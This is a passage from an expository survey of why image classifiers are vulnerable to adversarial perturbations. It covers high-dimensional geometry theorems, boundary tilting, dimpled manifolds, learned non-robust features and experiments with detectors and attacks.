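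The small gap between the typical point and the boundary keeps random noise from exposing the weakness. In a variant of the model, the classes fill two half-balls that touch along their flat faces, so there is no gap between them. Most points then lie about 1/√n from the boundary, and random noise of a fixed length moves a point a similar distance towards or away from it. The noise therefore changes a steady share of the labels, however large n becomes.

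### Claims that the failure is unavoidable

The crowding of volume near a slice through the middle is an example of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies a short distance from any set that is not too small. If the points a classifier mislabels form such a set, almost every correctly labelled point is close to a mislabelled one, whatever the classifier's design.

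In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task where they could prove this. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point belongs to. They trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors in 20 million new ones. A gradient search along the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

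Their theorem assumes that points are spread evenly over the inner sphere and that the classifier mislabels some share of them. For a given share, the errors are farthest from the average point when they form a single round cap. In 500 dimensions even a cap with 1% of the area reaches almost to the equator, where most of the sphere lies. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most of the order of

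Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where p is the accuracy and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve falls. An accuracy of 99% gives a distance of about 0.10. To raise it to 0.23, the classifier may make only one error in 10 million. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) proves a similar result for strings of n random bits: if a classifier has a constant error rate, changing a number of bits of the order of √n is enough to reach an error.

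The errors on the inner sphere are ordinary data points. Gilmer and colleagues infer that no detector could work in such a setting, because nothing about an adversarial input would reveal tampering. But their theorem does not make errors inevitable. A network that squares its inputs solved the sphere task perfectly when it had unlimited training data. The researchers also doubted that the result carries over to real images. For MNIST, they constructed an imaginary set of errors that covers 1% of the data and lies at an average distance of 6.6 from the digits. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so the geometry of the digits would have allowed much more robustness than the network achieved.

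A stronger claim covers classifiers that make no errors at all. It comes from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, who asked *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018). They treat pictures as points in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1, and make two assumptions about a class. Its probability density never exceeds some number U, where U = 1 means that the class is spread evenly over the whole cube, and the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to it. A random picture from the class is then either mislabelled already or within L2 distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

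1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

For U = 1, the bound is 85% at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 and 99.3% at ε = 1. The bound is weak for L-infinity budgets below 1, and at 8/255 it falls below zero and guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues show that a better proof could not strengthen it much, because some regions of the cube do expand that slowly under the L-infinity norm.

The theorem holds for every way of labeling the points in the cube, including the way a person would label them. If it applied to photographs at these budgets, a tiny change could turn almost any photograph into one that people would label differently. But changes that small don't alter people's labels, so one of the theorem's assumptions must fail for photographs, probably the limit on density.

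Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, make assumptions about the network but almost none about the data. They consider convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the picture, with two classes, a fixed number of layers, layer widths that do not grow too much, and smooth activation functions, which excludes max(0, x). "Most" means that the weights are random, as they are before training. For any large enough picture with values between -1 and 1, a single gradient step changes the label with probability at least 95%, and the length of that step does not depend on the size of the picture.

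Relative to the length of the picture as a vector, the step is of the order of 1/√n, where n is again the number of input values. The proof has the form of the linear argument:

- The score is at most some constant a.
- The gradient has at least some length C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The slope therefore stays above 2C/3, so a path of length 2a/C that follows the gradient lowers the score by at least 4a/3, which is enough to change its sign. Goodfellow and colleagues assumed this local linearity, which is proven here for the network. However, the network is untrained, so its labels are arbitrary before and after the step. The theorem does not cover the effects of training, which can make the gradient larger or smaller.

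### When a class fills only a corner of the space

The bound on the cube quickly becomes uninformative as a class becomes less spread out. Suppose the images of a class use only nine tenths of the range of each of their 3,072 values. They then fit into a box with a volume of 0.9^3,072, or about 10⁻¹⁴¹, so U must be more than 10¹⁴⁰. Even at ε = 10, twenty times the usual budget, the bound is below zero.

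Pal, Sulam and Vidal built a general reply on this in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023). They call a class concentrated (a later paper uses the clearer term "localised") if nearly all its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. They prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised. Localisation alone is not sufficient, because two small regions can lie side by side, but a robust classifier does exist if the regions are also far enough apart. In their example on a 100-dimensional sphere, a classifier became quite robust once both classes occupied small regions.

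Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, measured how localised real classes are. They took photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), photographs of food (Food-30) and AI-generated pictures labelled by the program that made them (ResynthDB). For each class they computed the volume of a box that encloses all its pictures, with sides along the main directions in which the pictures vary. For the seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average class had a volume of about e^(−0.80n), or 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. At 96 by 96 pixels the exponent was −2.91n. With volumes like these, the cube theorem guarantees nothing at the perturbation sizes that fool networks. (The formula above includes their correction of a misprint in its exponent.)

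The exact volumes are not very reliable. The method needs more pictures than dimensions, so the researchers expanded each class from only 300 originals to at least 30,000 pictures by rotating, cropping and filtering them. A box around such copies may be much smaller than the region that all possible photographs of the class would occupy. The general finding still holds, because neighbouring pixels in photographs have similar values, and this alone keeps photographs out of nearly all of the cube. The researchers consider it generally intractable to determine whether classes of real images are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist.

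### The same pictures at higher resolution

MNIST and ImageNet pictures differ in content as well as size, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of dimension. Shafahi and colleagues therefore enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that this does not change the best possible robustness per pixel. Doubling the width and height doubles the L2 length of both the perturbation needed and the picture. Ordinary networks nevertheless became easier to fool as the digits grew, so the added weakness came from training. Networks for CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 values, were far more vulnerable than those for enlarged digits with 3,136. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

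Enlarged digits contain no new detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank detailed pictures to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. For each collection and resolution, they trained 16 networks, pairing each of four designs with ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input or removal of noise from it. They measured the mean squared change per value at which PGD could fool the network on 90% of the correctly labelled pictures. The table shows the results for the most robust network at each resolution, converted into a typical change per value, in brightness steps out of 255, and a total L2 length.

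| Pictures | Steps per value, 64 px | Steps per value, 400 px | L2 length, 64 px | L2 length, 400 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The change needed per value fell as image size increased in all three collections. On Food-30 and ResynthDB, it fell for all 16 combinations of design and defence. Forcing a label of the attacker's choice also took less change relative to an untargeted attack. On VegSeed, it took 3.8 times the mean squared change of an untargeted attack at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400.

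The last two columns complicate the researchers' description of this as a curse of dimensionality. The total length of the perturbation grew with resolution, but more slowly than the length of the pictures themselves, so each value needed less change. If the L2 distance to the boundary had stayed constant, as in the theorem on random networks, the mean squared change would have fallen by a factor of 39, the ratio between the numbers of values. If the networks had kept the robustness that enlarged digits allow, it would not have fallen at all. The measured factors lie between these two cases, at about 6 for Food-30, 15 for VegSeed and 23 for ResynthDB.

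Geometry does not force such a decline either. A classifier for large pictures could average each one down to 64 pixels and pass the result to a network trained on pictures of that kind. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so an attacker would need at least as large a change per value as against the small network alone. This classifier would lose fine detail, and in these experiments the networks for larger pictures generally had higher clean accuracy. The extra vulnerability therefore seems to come from how networks learn to use that detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or network design is the main cause. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, similarly says that concentration of measure is probably not a sufficient explanation.

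### How far linearity explains the failure

Some strongly non-linear classifiers also have adversarial inputs, including the network that squares its inputs. Its decision boundary on the sphere task is a stretched sphere with 500 adjustable axes, and it makes no errors only if the length of every axis is between the two radii. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on one million points, most of the axes had the wrong length. The errors along different axes cancelled for a typical point, so 20 million random tests found no mistakes, but an attacker could cause one by moving along a single bad axis. Other examples are networks that have learned to resist the single straight step of the fast gradient sign method but not attacks with several steps.

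Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain all the errors that networks share. They also tested a classifier made of radial basis functions, which respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern and so are far from linear. The fast gradient sign method made it misclassify 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. This kind of non-linearity limits the damage, but their attempts to train deeper networks with similar resistance failed, as these networks had high error rates even on their training pictures.

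Linear classifiers need not be fragile. Suppose one class consists of dark pictures with values near 0.25, the other of light pictures with values near 0.75, and a classifier adds up all 3,072 values with weights of 0.05. The aligned perturbation still shifts the score by 4.8 and still has 55 times the effect of a perturbation with random signs. But a typical picture's score is 38 away from the boundary, so no label changes. A small change per pixel is enough only if the classes differ little along the direction of the weights.

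## Where decision boundaries lie relative to the data

The classifier for dark and light pictures was robust because its weights pointed along the difference between the two classes. Other weights can give the same accuracy but put the decision boundary much closer to the pictures. This is possible because photographs occupy only a thin part of the space of possible images. Training and testing determine where the boundary runs within that part but leave it largely unconstrained elsewhere.

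### Boundary tilting

Suppose every picture has two values, a and b, and b is always 0.5. Cats have a above 0.5 and dogs have a below it. Compare two linear classifiers that answer "cat" when their score is positive:

s₁ = a − 0.5

s₂ = (a − 0.5) + 10(b − 0.5)

The last term is zero for every real picture, so both classifiers label all of them correctly. The cat at (0.7, 0.5) is 0.2 away from the first boundary but only 0.2 / √(1² + 10²), or about 0.02, away from the second. The shortest path to the second boundary changes b ten times as much as a and leads to pictures unlike any in either class, so testing on real pictures cannot distinguish the two classifiers.

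In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) proposed boundary tilting as an alternative to the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues. They objected that the attacker's shift grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score it has to overcome. When they enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels across, the L2 length of the perturbation needed to fool a linear classifier on 99% of them rose from 4.6 to 31. The length grew roughly in proportion to the image width, so the change per pixel stayed about the same.

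Their analysis measures tilt against the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each picture to the class whose average picture is closer. This classifier's weight vector points along the line between the two averages. The deviation angle δ is the angle between that vector and the weight vector of the classifier under study. If the averages are 2m apart and the boundary passes midway between them, each average is m · cos δ from the boundary, a distance that shrinks towards zero as δ approaches 90 degrees.

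Real pictures vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so tilting the boundary changes some labels. Suppose the pictures follow a bell curve with variance v along the original weights and v_z along the direction of the tilt. Increasing the tilt from θ₁ to θ₂ then changes this share of the labels:

(1/π) · [ arctan(√(v_z/v) · tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v_z/v) · tan θ₁) ]

Tanay and Griffin give an example in which v_z is a millionth of v. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels. It also brings the boundary about six times closer to the class averages, if those averages do not differ in the direction of the tilt. By the same formula, tilting the boundary to 89 degrees would change 1.8% of the labels and bring it 57 times closer than at 9 degrees.

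They attribute strong tilting to overfitting. In their experiments with linear classifiers, a heavy penalty on large weights kept the boundary close to that of the nearest-centroid classifier, while a very light penalty let it tilt to fit quirks of the training images. The mathematics covers only linear classifiers, so it leaves open whether deep networks also have tilted boundaries. The adversarial perturbations for linear classifiers on digits are easy to see and resemble an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas those that fool deep networks are faint and look like noise.

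### The dimpled manifold

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) applied a similar idea to networks whose decision boundaries can curve. They assume that natural images lie on or near a manifold, which is a flat or curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. In their illustration, red and blue clusters of points form a chessboard on a flat sheet halfway up a cube. When they trained a small network on such points, its boundary was a nearly horizontal surface close to the sheet, with shallow dimples below the red clusters and above the blue ones, rather than the vertical walls one might expect between the colours.

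"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" divides training into two phases. In the first, which is usually fast, the decision boundary moves close to the manifold of real images. In the second, the boundary forms dimples, bending just enough to pass on the correct side of each training example. The dimples can be shallow if the network's confidence changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold, but this steepness also lets small perturbations change the prediction. An attacker moves an image a tiny distance ε to the boundary and another ε beyond it, where the network assigns the wrong label with high confidence. The perturbation looks like noise because it is perpendicular to the direction toward real images of the other class.

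Shamir and colleagues argue that adversarial training deepens the dimples, whereas *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) had conjectured that it removes the tilt. Either idea would explain why perturbations that fool robust networks tend to resemble the wrong class, so we cannot use this resemblance to choose between them.

To test the two phases, Shamir and colleagues tracked the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the decision boundary while a network trained. The distance dropped during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further. But it was already small before training, as the theorem on random networks suggests, so the first phase explains only part of why the boundary lies close to the images.

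Their other main test compared attacks along the manifold with attacks perpendicular to it. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from that code. Small changes to the code show which directions run along the manifold. They restricted each step of PGD either to those directions or to the perpendicular ones. Perpendicular attacks needed perturbations only 1% to 3% longer than unrestricted attacks did, while attacks along the manifold needed much longer ones.

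| Pictures | Manifold dimensions / input values | Length needed along the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack | Expected for equally many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 / 784 | 3.6 times | 7.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 / 3,072 | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 / 150,528 | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

The last column gives a baseline for these results. If the gradient favoured no direction, restricting it to k of n dimensions would leave about √(k/n) of its length, so an attack would have to move about √(n/k) times as far. Only the CIFAR-10 network was harder to fool along the manifold than this calculation predicts. CIFAR-10 was also the only dataset on which Shamir and colleagues found unrestricted perturbations closer to perpendicular to the manifold than a random direction would be. Short paths to the boundary leave the manifold mainly because almost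 all directions do.

The estimated manifold captures some of the data's real structure, because perturbations along it change visible features. For example, one perturbation opened the loops of an 8 to turn it into a 2. But Gilmer and colleagues found with concentric spheres that errors can also lie on the data manifold itself. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not yet explain why perturbations transfer between networks.

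### Directions that training never touches

A steep gradient perpendicular to the data can arise simply because training never adjusts some of the weights. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved this for a network of the form

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ · x)

with m neurons and d input values. The sign of N(x) decides between two classes. Training adjusts the vectors wᵢ, which start at random, and leaves the numbers uᵢ fixed. All training pictures lie in a flat subspace through the origin, and ℓ dimensions are perpendicular to it.

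Each training step changes wᵢ by a weighted sum of training pictures. That sum lies in the subspace, so the part of wᵢ perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. In the cat-and-dog example, subtracting 0.5 from b would make it always zero. The update to b's weight is a multiple of b, so the weight would keep its starting value, however unhelpful.

If k of the m neurons are active for a picture in the subspace, the perpendicular part of the network's gradient there has a length of at least

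√( kℓ / (2md) )

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). With half the neurons active and 90% of the dimensions unused, the bound is about 0.47, whatever the size of the picture. A picture whose values are all around 1 has length √d, which keeps growing with d. The network's output grows much more slowly for the pictures nearest the boundary, because training nearly stops once it labels them with a comfortable margin. Relative to the picture, the change needed to cancel that output therefore becomes small.

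A steep gradient at one point does not guarantee that the label changes farther along, but a second theorem shows that the label does change. The same direction works for every picture in the subspace, and only the sign and length of the perturbation depend on the picture. Unlike the gradient bound, this theorem restricts the size of the network. It requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) · log(m²d), which allows at most eight neurons when there are 3,072 input values, so it does not cover networks of practical size.

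Real photographs only roughly satisfy the assumption about the data. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions hold 95% of the variance, and the rest is spread over more than 2,800 others. Training therefore adjusts the weights in those remaining directions too, though the data vary little along them. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

If leftover random weights cause the vulnerability, shrinking them should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues show that smaller starting weights lower the perpendicular gradient, as does a penalty that shrinks all weights a little at each step. They tested smaller starting weights on a three-layer network and MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. The attacker then needed longer perturbations when unrestricted or limited to the perpendicular directions, but hardly any longer when limited to the subspace. Because only the starting weights changed,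 this is good evidence for the mechanism in small networks.

### Measuring the boundary around real pictures

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs might resemble the rational numbers, which a random draw almost never produces even though there is one arbitrarily close to every real number. Tilted and dimpled boundaries would instead stay close to the images over wide areas.

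Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the distance to the decision boundary from 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks labelled correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also tried 100 random mixtures of the directions already found, to see whether the boundary was farther away between them.

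As Paiton and colleagues added directions, the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and in most cases the boundary stayed close between those directions. For the ordinary network, perturbations became noticeable to the eye only beyond the 50th direction. The researchers conclude that adversarial inputs are not isolated and that sharp spikes in the boundary do not cause them. Their figures count only mixtures of directions that reached the boundary before any pixel left its permitted range (at least 40% of mixtures for the ordinary network), so the average distance over all mixtures could be larger.

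These results are compatible with the failure of random noise to change predictions, since only about 13% of the noise's length in 3,072 dimensions lies inside any given set of 50 directions. They fit less well with flat boundaries, because a CIFAR-10 picture has nine wrong classes, and if the boundaries with those classes were flat, an exact search would find no further path after the ninth direction. Fifty nearby crossings suggest that the boundaries bend around the picture. They also fit less well with the simplest version of the dimpled manifold, which has only one short perpendicular path for each wrong class.

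Adversarial training moved the decision boundary farther from the data and made it flatter. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the network's design or its accuracy on clean images did.

### How much of the space each class region fills

All these studies start from real pictures and look a short way around them. Salvatore and colleagues asked instead what the whole set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class looks like. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class and define it as

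{ x : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

where x is any image with values between 0 and 1, and p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c.

To draw a sample from this region, they start with an image of random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that raises log p(c | x), keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They stop once p(c | x) exceeds 0.9, and they collect up to a million images this way.

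Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio. It uses the variances λⱼ of the samples along their main directions of variation:

(Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. A second estimate compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, since these distances become more similar as the dimension rises. The number of samples this method needs grows exponentially with the dimension, so its results for the network's regions are lower bounds.

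| Network | Input values | Participation ratio of a class region | Participation ratio of natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small pictures | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size pictures | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the nearest-neighbour estimate was at least 500, compared with about 20 for natural images. The model CLIP scores how well a picture matches a caption. Its region for a given caption consists of the pictures that score at least 0.6, about twice what ordinary photographs score for a simple caption. The region for a caption of random letters was about as large as the region for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like noise.

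Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions fills most of the space, so that every image lies close to every class. To make this precise, they model a region as a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions, centred at a random point of the D-dimensional cube of images. The expected squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

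where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes. In the first term, each dimension perpendicular to the ellipsoid contributes 1/6, which is the mean squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. With D = 3,072 and a small d, the squared distance is therefore about 500.

In their simulation with half-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell to about 50 when d reached 3,072. The formula gives about 11, since R is then 19.3 and √(d/6) is 22.6. It overstates the drop because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere of similar size, while a random point lies outside the ellipsoid mostly along its short axes. An exact calculation of the nearest point gives about 52, which confirms the simulated drop.

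### From high dimension to fragility

Even the simulated distance is too large to explain adversarial inputs. A squared distance of 52 is an L2 distance of about 7.2, but a perturbation within the usual 8/255 limit has an L2 length of at most 1.74. At full dimension, the first term of the formula vanishes, and the distance depends only on the ellipsoid's size and shape. A set can therefore have full dimension and still be far from almost every point, as a ball of radius 0.01 in 3,072 dimensions is.

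Strictly speaking, each of these class regions has the full 3,072 dimensions in every network, as long as it contains at least one image. A network's output changes continuously, so if an image's class probability is above 0.9, any small enough change to the image keeps the probability above 0.9. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread across those dimensions.

That spread depends on how the samples were made. A million images of random noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as that of the ordinary network's class regions. If a small change to a noise image is enough to make the network classify it confidently, the samples remain nearly as spread out as the noise. The high ratio shows that the region has points close to random images everywhere, but the dimension was supposed to explain that closeness, so the ratio is partly another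 measure of it.

Salvatore and colleagues tested the predictions that networks with higher robust accuracy have class regions of lower dimension and that those regions are farther from random images. Both correlations appeared across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The participation ratio, a measure of dimension, fell to about 250 for the most robust networks, and the squared distance from random images rose from near zero to about 600. Distances to the "truck" region were slightly shorter from natural images than from noise, but the two closely matched across networks. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

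Samples from most regions looked like noise. Only the most robust networks produced any recognisable animals, and these few came from the networks' lowest-dimensional regions. In one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, horses, dogs and deer were recognisable, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80 respectively.

These correlations would also appear if robustness caused the lower ratio. In a robust network, the search has to move a noise image much farther to make the network confident, which erases more of the original randomness. Robust networks also typically give correctly labelled test pictures a probability of only 60% to 70%, whereas ordinary networks often give more than 95%. Using a fixed 90% threshold for both therefore adds to the effect by selecting a more extreme set of images for the robust networks, which would make their regions smaller and more distant even without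 any other difference.

One network in the study shows that robust accuracy can change a great deal while the ratio hardly changes. Its robust accuracy was 43.21%, but the ratio for its "frog" region was still 3,016. The ratio differed widely between classes and was 1,397 for the "dog" region.

To establish the direction of cause, researchers would need to shrink the regions directly and then attack the network, but none of the 18 networks was trained for that purpose. In a related experiment, Ren, Du and colleagues (*Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, 2026) trained small networks to keep each class compact and separate in the hidden layers. These networks resisted random noise and the single-step FGSM attack better than ordinary ones, but neither noise nor FGSM is a strong test of robustness.

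### Whether adversarial inputs lie near a boundary

How far an adversarial input lies past the decision boundary depends on when the attack stops, even if the clean image is close to the boundary. DeepFool's results lie right next to the boundary, while PGD usually keeps raising the loss within its perturbation limit and can go well past it. In the Carlini–Wagner attack, the margin κ sets how far past the boundary to go.

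In the cat-and-dog example, the tilted classifier gives the cat a score of 0.2. A step of 0.02 moves the picture to the boundary, and a step of 0.04 changes the score to −0.2. The altered picture is now as far from the boundary as the original was, so the classifier's confidence in "dog" equals its earlier confidence in "cat". The panda mislabelled as a gibbon is a real example of such a high-confidence error. Salvatore and colleagues' search, which started from natural images, produced more of these errors because it stopped only when the wrong class had a probability above 90%.

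Some detection methods nevertheless assume that adversarial inputs are unusually close to a boundary. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, reasoned that such inputs should become unstable when part of the picture is hidden. They slide a dark square across the picture from left to right and top to bottom, classify the picture at each of n positions, and compute

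H = (1/n) Σᵢ ( −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ · log₂ pᵢⱼ )

where pᵢⱼ is the probability of class j with the square at position i. The inner sum is the entropy of the network's answer. It is zero when the network is certain and reaches 3.32 when all ten classes are equally likely. By default, the detector flags any picture with H above 0.1. A network that gave 98.7% to one class and the rest to a single other class at every position would score about 0.1.

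Li and colleagues tested the idea on 1,800 clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 1,800 adversarial inputs, 200 from each of nine attacks. The adversarial inputs generally had higher scores than the clean ones. The detector's accuracy was above 62% in most combinations of classifier and attack, and 96.5% in the best case, compared with 50% for guessing.

Inputs from PGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD and two other multi-step gradient attacks had scores much like those of clean pictures. These attacks can push an input well past the boundary, which suggests that instability under occlusion comes from how an attack stops and is not common to all adversarial inputs. This remains an inference, because Li and colleagues did not derive the scores from measured distances to the boundary. Their score also mixes instability with uncertainty. If a network is equally unsure at every position of the square, H is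 high even though hiding parts of the picture changes nothing.

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, had already built an attack, OptMargin, against this kind of assumption. It searches for adversarial inputs that keep their wrong label under small perturbations. These inputs evaded a defence that examined only a small ball around each picture.

Warren He and colleagues then searched farther out and in more directions, recording the distances to the surrounding boundaries and the classes beyond them. By these measures, the surroundings of OptMargin inputs still differed from those of clean images. An input can therefore be far enough from its nearest boundary to pass a local check and still lie in an unusual part of its class region. They tested only a few attacks, none designed to imitate the wider surroundings of a clean image, and hoped their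 findings would lead to more evasive attacks.

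## What the network's learned features contribute

In both the boundary tilting and dimpled manifold accounts, the shortest path to the boundary has little to do with the difference between the classes. Since 2019, researchers have proposed three accounts in which that path depends on what the network has learned. The path may follow patterns that predict the label, the few informative directions the network has kept, or overlaps between the features it stores.

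### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to alter

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) claimed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain patterns that people do not notice but that predict the label, even on new pictures. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns these patterns along with features people recognize, such as ears and tails. A small perturbation can reverse the unnoticed patterns.

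Their definitions cover two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst change within the perturbation budget:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

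A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

Suppose that every cat picture has 3,072 values and contains a fixed pattern that raises half of them by 2 brightness steps and lowers the other half by 2. Dog pictures contain the reverse pattern, and everything else is random, with a standard deviation of 20 steps per value. A person would not see the pattern, but a feature that adds up all the values with the pattern's signs averages out the randomness and has a usefulness of 0.98 out of a possible 1. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8 steps can turn every +2 into −6 and every −2 into +6. The feature's usefulness then falls to −2.95, so it points to the wrong class three times as strongly as it pointed to the right one.

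As in the local linearity account, the attack makes many small changes whose effects add up. Ilyas and colleagues add that the network has weights that allow this because those weights improve accuracy on unseen pictures.

They also analyse two classes of normally distributed images. The most accurate classifier for these gives extra weight to directions in which the images vary little. Suppose the class averages lie at ±1 along direction a, with a standard deviation of 1, and at ±0.1 along direction b, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A classifier that uses only a is 84% accurate, and its boundary is 1 away from each average. The best classifier weights b 40 times as heavily as a and is 98.7% accurate, but its boundary is only 0.125 away. This boundary is tilted, as Tanay and Griffin proposed, but the tilt improves accuracy on new data, so it is not overfitting.

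### Two experiments with altered training sets

To test whether the data cause the vulnerability, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they recorded the activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They then started from a different, randomly chosen picture and changed its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations. They gave the new picture the label of the training picture whose activations it matched. Features that the robust network ignores should therefore no longer predict the label.

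They trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, without any attacks. As a control, they used the same procedure to build a second set from an ordinary network's activations.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Ordinary, set built from robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
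| Ordinary, set built from ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Ordinary training therefore produced a partly robust network when only the training images were changed. But at the usual L2 budget of 0.5, the network's robust accuracy was less than a third of what adversarial training gives.

The other experiment kept only the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues gave each training picture a target class and perturbed the picture, by at most 0.5 in L2 norm, so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They replaced the correct label with the target, so almost every picture in the resulting set looks mislabeled to a person. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on clean pictures with their correct labels.

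With random targets, the new network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. In a harder variant, the target was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer". A network that learned from what people see in these pictures would get nearly every test picture wrong, but the new network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet version. The perturbations must therefore contain information about the target class that carries over to real photographs, which random blind spots in one network would not provide.

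This could also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar pictures would learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the perturbed pictures with next-class labels. The original network's adversarial inputs most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

### Objections and a replication

Some adversarial inputs don't use such features. In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran made perturbations that fooled one network while a group of similarly trained networks kept the correct label. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated this experiment and those of Ilyas and colleagues. Networks trained on ordinary adversarial inputs with the attacker's labels scored 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for next-class targets. Networks trained on Nakkiran's kind of input scored 11.3%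 and 7.8%, about what guessing would give.

Crawford and colleagues call these inputs adversarial bugs. Randomly cropping, rotating and recolouring them restored the correct label in 86% of cases, compared with under 5% for ordinary PGD inputs. Ilyas and colleagues had accepted that such inputs exist, but argued that useful non-robust features would keep networks vulnerable anyway.

To find out how common the bugs are, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of each attacked network from different random starting weights. They measured how far a perturbation changed the copies' average output, as a fraction of the typical difference between clean pictures of the two classes. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of successful PGD inputs at a budget of 1/255 hardly changed the copies' output, scoring below 0.1, but only 0.2% scored that low at the usual budget of 8/255. Nearly all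 of the attacks at the usual budget therefore affect something that the copies share. The copies may share it because of patterns in the pictures, but this is an assumption, since similar networks could also arrange their internal features in similar ways.

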